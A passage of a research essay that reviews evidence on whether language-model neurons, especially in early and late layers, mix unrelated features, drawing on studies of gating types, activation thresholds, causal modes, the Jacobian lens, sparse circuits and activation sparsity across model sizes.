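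A model can be overconfident when predicting text on any subject, so an entropy neuron could have extremely varied inputs and still have one function. In one case study, these neurons lowered the model's confidence when it continued a repeated sequence.

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Such a neuron might promote "the", "of" and the comma, which share no meaning, so an annotator looking for a concept could wrongly conclude that its output mixes features.

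### Comparing input and output weights

Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by comparing their two input weight vectors, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$, with the output vector $w_{\text{out}}$. They count two vectors as aligned if their cosine similarity is above 0.5 and as opposed if it is below −0.5. For the gate weights, the sign doesn't matter.

| | $w_{\text{gate}}$ aligned with or opposed to $w_{\text{out}}$ | Neither |
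|---|---|---|
| $w_{\text{in}}$ aligned with $w_{\text{out}}$ | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| $w_{\text{in}}$ opposed to $w_{\text{out}}$ | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Neither | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron strengthens the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron weakens it. The conditional types do so only when the gate detects something else. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons belong to the five types other than orthogonal output, and more than 80% of those are conditional enrichment neurons. These five types make up as much as half of the neurons in layers 7 to 11. Relatively few late-layer neurons belong to them, and those that do are often depletion or proportional change neurons.

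Most late neurons in this model therefore write a direction that differs from the ones they read. We would expect this of neurons that turn features into predictions, but it isn't evidence for or against mixing. Suppose a neuron's input weights and output vector both point halfway between "French" and "cooking". They align perfectly, so it counts as an enrichment neuron, but it is polysemantic in both what it reads and what it writes.

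Gerstner and Schütze examined six late neurons from OLMo-7B individually. One of them promotes "well" when the model is already predicting it, for instance after "Oh,". Both sets of the neuron's input weights detect this prediction, but in different ways, since the two sets are nearly perpendicular. An unrelated input has to match both sets to produce a strong positive activation, which should make accidental activations rarer.

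Another of the six, neuron 9634 in layer 31, does seem to have accidental triggers. Its positive activations suppress the word "again", often where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". Its strongest negative activations promote "again", but they occur in texts with no obvious connection to the word. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that unrelated features happen to push the residual stream away from "again", and that the neuron corrects this. If so, its inputs look mixed because it removes interference from other features.

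They chose all six neurons because their outputs were easy to interpret, and they warn that the findings may not apply to polysemantic neurons.

### A student project on T5

The most direct claim that late neurons are polysemantic comes from a Stanford course project, Smalling and Saberi's *Interpreting Transformers through Activation Sparsity*. They studied a version of T5, a Google model whose encoder processes a question and whose 12-layer decoder writes the answer. They counted a neuron as active when it was among the ten most active in its layer. For neurons that were active 1 to 2% of the time, they asked GPT-3.5 whether the associated tokens had any themes. It found themes for 117 of 298 neurons (39%) in the final decoder layer, the highest share among the decoder layers they tried. They described these neurons as "almost always polysemantic".

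The test almost guaranteed that last finding. GPT-3.5 could list up to three themes per neuron, and the sample "yes" answer in its instructions combined Italian food with infrastructure, so a neuron with two or three clear themes passed as easily as one with a single theme. It is also hard to tell whether the themes come from the neurons or from the test material, because the questions cover only a few dozen Wikipedia articles. One neuron's themes were immunology, photosynthesis and chloroplasts, which could simply reflect the articles on those subjects.

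For the decoder, Smalling and Saberi matched neurons to the tokens the model was writing rather than to the text it had received. This could favour the last layer, which is closest to the output. They say the comparison between layers needs a more robust analysis. The project is modest evidence that late neurons often have recognisable themes, but it can't show whether they have more unrelated themes than earlier neurons.

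### Is there more mixing than in the middle layers?

The evidence that late-layer neurons respond to varied inputs is much stronger than the evidence that they mix features again. Nobody has counted the unrelated triggers of randomly chosen neurons in both the middle and late layers of one model. Explanation scores fall with depth in GPT-2 XL, but in Llama they rise again after the first third of the layers. A description of the preceding text would also fit the " an" neuron badly, even though its only function is to promote that token.

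Less is known about mixed outputs. The best examples of neurons with a single function are ones that researchers selected for having one, and the kurtosis test can't distinguish one set of promoted tokens from two. The students found an average of 1.1 concepts per output vector in GPT-2, which suggests little mixing, but they probably missed some concepts.

In theory, some neurons near the output should share unrelated features, because possible next tokens exclude one another, just as phrases of the same length do. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the scores of "1970" and "cheddar" in a history book, where their probabilities are 10% and 0.001%. The probability of "1970" rises to 45%, while that of "cheddar" rises only to 0.0045%. Promoting the unrelated word does almost no harm unless both words are plausible. Retokenization should also encourage sharing, since a model has to produce about as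 many multi-token words and phrases as it processes in its input.

The weight statistic that Gurnee and colleagues used suggests that features share neurons less in Pythia's later layers. This doesn't rule out mixing there, because the statistic leaves out the output vectors and so would not detect a neuron that promotes both years and cheeses.

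## Does the trend change when neurons are judged by strong activations and outputs?

Most neurons in recent language models seem to have one main meaning if researchers ignore weak activations or judge each neuron by what it adds to the residual stream. Researchers at Goodfire, Anthropic and Transluce published evidence for this in 2026. Their main figures are for whole models, so they are only indirect evidence about differences between layers, but one is high enough to limit how many early-layer neurons could be mixing unrelated phrases.

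### What counts as a strong activation?

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main function, though many also have minor offshoots of it. About 7% have two related functions, and the remaining 2 to 4% are unexplained. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted. By contrast, the 2023 project that produced the explanation scores for GPT-2 XL found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

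Counting poles instead of neurons accounts for some of this difference. If 10% of poles fail the test, 10 to 20% of neurons have at least one failing pole, depending on how often both of a neuron's poles fail. Counting neurons with two clean but unrelated poles as polysemantic would raise the share further. In Pythia, counting poles would change very little, because GELU keeps a neuron's negative activations close to zero.

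Cammarata says that the share of poles with one job varies with depth, but gives percentages only for the model as a whole. The share also depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Weak activations mostly add related triggers. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

"Strong" can mean close to the neuron's maximum or among its top few percent of activations. For a neuron that responds to phrases, these definitions can lead to opposite conclusions, as an invented early-layer neuron shows:

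| What activates the neuron | Strength | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One piece of German spelling | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 200 unrelated phrases | 6 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 other unrelated phrases | 3 | 1% |
| Everything else | Below 0.5 | 98.9% |

If we count only activations above 80% of the maximum, this neuron has one trigger and looks monosemantic. With a 50% threshold, it has 201. If we instead count the strongest 3% of tokens, it has all 2,201, because each phrase is so rare that thousands of them fit within 3% of the text. So ignoring weak activations doesn't necessarily hide that phrases share a neuron. Cammarata is wary of any standard threshold and prefers to follow the range of activations that each neuron has learned.

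Weak activations may also be useful. GELU turns an input of −0.5 into −0.15 and an input of −2 into −0.05, so a neuron that seems inactive can still pass on a small signal. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) reports that a subset of neurons, which it calls entangled, uses this negative range to process syntax. Setting weak activations to zero would remove that signal. But a neuron that also helps with grammar this way doesn't necessarily mix unrelated topics.

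### How a neuron might acquire distant meanings

Some strong activations of a single pole also look unrelated to each other. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends from its original trigger to a related one, and from there to others. The neuron that began with "iy" could extend to "diy" because the strings share letters, and then to "do it yourself" because the meanings match.

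According to the superposition account, a network that runs out of neurons combines features because they rarely interfere, so the combination is close to arbitrary. The triggers could then start to activate the neuron in any order during training, with nothing to connect them. If the neuron instead developed through recursive generalization, "do it yourself" should start to activate it only after "diy" does.

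Much of the evidence for recursive generalization comes from InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a summary of Nick Cammarata's essay by the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes an experiment in which Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the model. All ten neurons were interpretable, and each covered a broader category than before. One of them detected curves at different angles that had previously taken ten neurons to detect.

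This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons always forces unrelated features together. But curves at different angles belong to a natural broader category, and phrases often don't. A neuron that represented "social security" and "prime factors" as one category would be of little use for predicting the next word. A shortage could therefore produce neurons for broader categories in an image model and neurons shared by unrelated phrases in the early layers of a language model.

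InceptionV1 also shows that a trend with depth can come from a model's architecture. Researchers originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that the original design had overloaded the later layers and that weak interpretability tools had made them look even less interpretable. The late layers were the confusing ones in InceptionV1, which is the opposite of the trend in Pythia. But Pythia also has an unusual design, in which attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, and this could affect its early layers in particular.

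Even if a neuron acquired its triggers through a series of reasonable steps, they are no easier to tell apart. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that first responds to rapeseed flowers, then also to yellow objects, round objects and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Later layers would still have to distinguish flowers from vegetables when the neuron activates. Almost any two things can be connected through enough intermediate steps, so recursive generalization is most convincing when researchers have observed the steps during training.

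The early phrase neurons in Pythia would be a good test because researchers can trace them through the model's saved checkpoints, as Quirke and colleagues did with a German neuron. The checkpoints could show whether 70M.L1.N111 came to respond to "prime factors" and "International Coven" through a series of related phrases or acquired the two responses independently.

### Grouping a neuron's roles into modes

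Tigges and colleagues asked whether the model uses a neuron in the same way each time, rather than whether the neuron's triggers look related. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. This model also has a shared expert that processes every token.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how much the model depends on weak activations. For every token and layer, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, leaving the shared expert unchanged (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). The loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, for example, the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 6%. The procedure kept the same number of neurons in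 every layer, so the result doesn't show whether some layers depend more on weak activations than others.

They then traced the small circuit around each strong activation, made up of the earlier neurons that caused it and the later neurons that used it. In a simple ungated model, and leaving aside normalisation, the direct contribution of an earlier neuron $u$ to the input of neuron $i$ is

$$a_u\,(v_u \cdot w_i)$$

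where $a_u$ is the earlier neuron's activation, $v_u$ is its output vector, and $w_i$ is the later neuron's input weights. Activations with similar circuits form a group, which Tigges and colleagues call a mode. For example, if the same earlier neurons activate a neuron on "Denver" and on "Boulder", and the same later neurons use the result, the two activations belong to one mode, even though the words differ. The paper's own examples include a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

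Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had a few modes, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. "Most" is a much weaker result than 90%, though. A rare mode can also have a small effect on average but a large one when it occurs.

Modes are well suited to testing whether neurons are shared among phrases. If "social security" and "prime factors" share an early neuron, attention should bring in different information for each phrase, and different later neurons should use the result. A neuron shared among hundreds of phrases should therefore have many modes. But first-layer neurons have no earlier MLP neurons, so their circuits would have to include tokens and attention heads to reveal the difference.

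Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe them. Another model used each description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. If half of the passages activated the neuron, the model must have recognised at least 90% of those. That is far more than the half covered by the older GPT-2 XL descriptions that Huang and colleagues tested, though the comparison is loose because they counted even the faintest activations.

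The descriptions predicted activations less well token by token. When Tigges and colleagues replaced strong activations with simulated ones, they reversed 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most the method could have reversed. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description identifies something the neuron responds to, but it can't rule out other triggers.

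The three results depend on strong activations, meaning those above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The figures do not distinguish early layers from middle ones, so an average accuracy of 95% could mean 95% in every layer, or 80% in the first quarter of the layers and 100% in the rest.

### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by their outputs. To read an output vector, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For the residual stream at layer $\ell$, averaging the Jacobian over many token positions gives a single matrix, $\bar{J}_\ell$, which estimates how a small addition at that layer would change the final residual stream. The scores for neuron $i$ are then roughly

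$$\text{token scores} = W_U\,\bar{J}_\ell\,v_i$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The rankings that Geva and colleagues used leave out $\bar{J}_\ell$, and so ignore everything that later layers do to the neuron's output.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons with very mixed inputs can still fit this result, as their "John" neuron shows. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it works in only one direction, which promotes "John" for both of its unrelated triggers. Avrahamy and colleagues found separable triggers in the gate weights of neurons in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and these could also lead to a single output.

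Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Geva and colleagues had worried that early layers might use different coordinates from the output matrix. If meanings are stable across layers, it is more reasonable to interpret an early neuron by projecting its output onto the vocabulary. But the first few layers could be exceptions, which would affect the same neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found responding to many phrases.

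The J-lens itself may also be less reliable there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some token positions contribute very noisy Jacobians, which distort the average. Their improved lens mostly discards such positions and includes a change from the R-lens, another version designed to make readings of early layers more faithful.

A count of neurons that add two concepts could also miss neurons shared among many. Suppose one neuron's output vector is an equal mixture of two perpendicular concept directions, and another's is an equal mixture of 100. Each concept's direction has a similarity of 0.71 with the first neuron's output vector, but only 0.10 with the second's. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and the best match among 128,000 random directions in that space would typically reach about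 0.07. The first neuron would therefore look clearly mixed, while the second might just look unreadable. This makes the 1% figure better evidence that few neurons have two clear outputs than that few are shared among hundreds of phrases.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Adding selected neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. We would expect this difference if neurons have clearer outputs than inputs. But Shone and Dunlap chose neurons that suited each task, so the results don't show how a typical neuron would perform.

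A neuron with a single output concept may still hold only part of a fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was spread over many individually interpretable neurons.

### Small circuits made of neurons

Transluce's *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* asks how many neurons a model needs for a particular task. The main test used Llama 3.1 8B and sentence openings such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are" instead of "is". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the two verbs' scores, and kept the neurons with the largest contributions as a circuit. They fixed the other neurons at their average activations.

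A good circuit has to preserve the model's behaviour, and removing it has to destroy that behaviour. Let $m$ be the difference between the scores of the correct verb and the wrong one. For the full model $M$, a circuit $C$ and an empty circuit $\varnothing$, the first property is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Completeness uses the same formula with everything outside the circuit in place of $C$, so a perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. If the difference is 5 in the full model, 0 with no circuit, 4.5 with only the circuit and 0.5 with only the rest, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

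About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores. Even a five-token sentence has about 2.3 million candidates, because the researchers counted each neuron separately at each token. In an earlier comparison, circuit size depended on which numbers researchers treated as neurons, with circuits built from neurons' activations about 100 times smaller than those built from the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which has no privileged basis.

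But a small circuit can contain highly polysemantic neurons. A neuron that detects plural subjects might also respond to mentions of cheese, and the test sentences wouldn't reveal it. The circuit sizes are totals for all layers, so they don't show whether early neurons are less specialised.

### More neurons per token in larger models

inneratom-ai repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study found the smallest share of neurons that could remain active on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

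| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied also looks less sparse when the shared expert is included. By their rule, it keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers this to 12%.

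These numbers make it harder to treat the typical neuron as a narrow detector. If the largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons on each token, then the average neuron is needed on 21.5% of tokens, and hardly any topic is that common. The claim that most neurons have one meaning could still be true, since a larger model might recognise more things in each token and need a separate neuron for each. Some neurons may also be needed almost all the time and others rarely, and the procedure may keep some neurons that are active but don't matter. Even so, Tigges and colleagues found neurons easiest to describe in the top and bottom 3% of their activations, and that model relies on many activations outside those ranges.

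Routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a neuron's weights match both Python keywords and cooking terms, but the router sends only code to its expert, the neuron will look dedicated to Python. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai compared the router's groups of tokens with groups from a standard clustering method. Neurons looked almost as selective within the clusters, so much of their apparent specialisation came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai didn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

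inneratom-ai reports one share for each model and no shares for individual layers. Repeating the test with a separate limit for each layer would show whether early layers need more of their neurons. That still wouldn't measure polysemanticity, but it would show where ignoring weak activations does the most damage.

### Which texts the tests include

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the Goodfire results may depend on the prompts and documents the researchers used. The post recommends testing neurons on nonsense text, patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and tokens that cause strange behaviour. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a similar problem in BERT, where the same coordinate seemed to have different meanings in different text collections.

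The choice of text could affect some layers more than others. Random strings of words contain few familiar phrases, so they would leave many early phrase neurons inactive while still activating neurons for single words. Patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt depend on more context, so they would probably reveal more about later neurons. A dataset with plenty of one kind of text and little of the other could make either early or later neurons look less polysemantic than they are.

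### Do these results contradict sharing among phrases?

Cammarata's estimate comes closest to contradicting it. If the audit sampled all layers of Qwen3-32B equally, poles without one main job would make up at most 40% of the first quarter of the layers, even if all such poles were there. Unexplained poles alone would make up at most 16%. In that case, most early neurons in this model could not be arbitrary mixtures of phrases, unless the threshold excluded many of the phrases or the audit counted them as related offshoots.

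The other results are compatible with more polysemanticity. Even if a majority of all neurons have one dominant mode, every neuron in the first quarter of the layers could have many. If Shone and Dunlap sampled the layers equally, their 1% figure means that at most 4% of cases in that quarter add two clear concepts, but it may not cover neurons that add a little of many concepts. The circuit results and the counts of neurons needed per token don't measure how many meanings a neuron has.

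Linsefors makes a more general argument against shared neurons. A Goodfire method called VPD, which divides a model's weights into parts, yielded fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If each part does one thing, the model has enough neurons that it doesn't need to share them. This conflicts with the argument that useful phrases greatly outnumber neurons. But a part that handles one rare phrase would be easy to miss, and the model could have enough neurons overall but too few in its early layers.

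The models also differ, as Qwen3-32B has gated neurons and more than four times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the compound-word tests. Voita and colleagues counted every activation and still found thousands of neurons for single words in the first half of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model. Early neurons can therefore look monosemantic even when weak activations count, and large models may have enough early neurons for some to be specific to common phrases as well.

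Both sides could examine the compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues published from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B, grouping each neuron's activations into modes. If later layers use one of these neurons differently after "social security" than after its other triggers, the neuron has several functions. If they use it the same way after every trigger, the triggers share a property that nobody has yet recognised.
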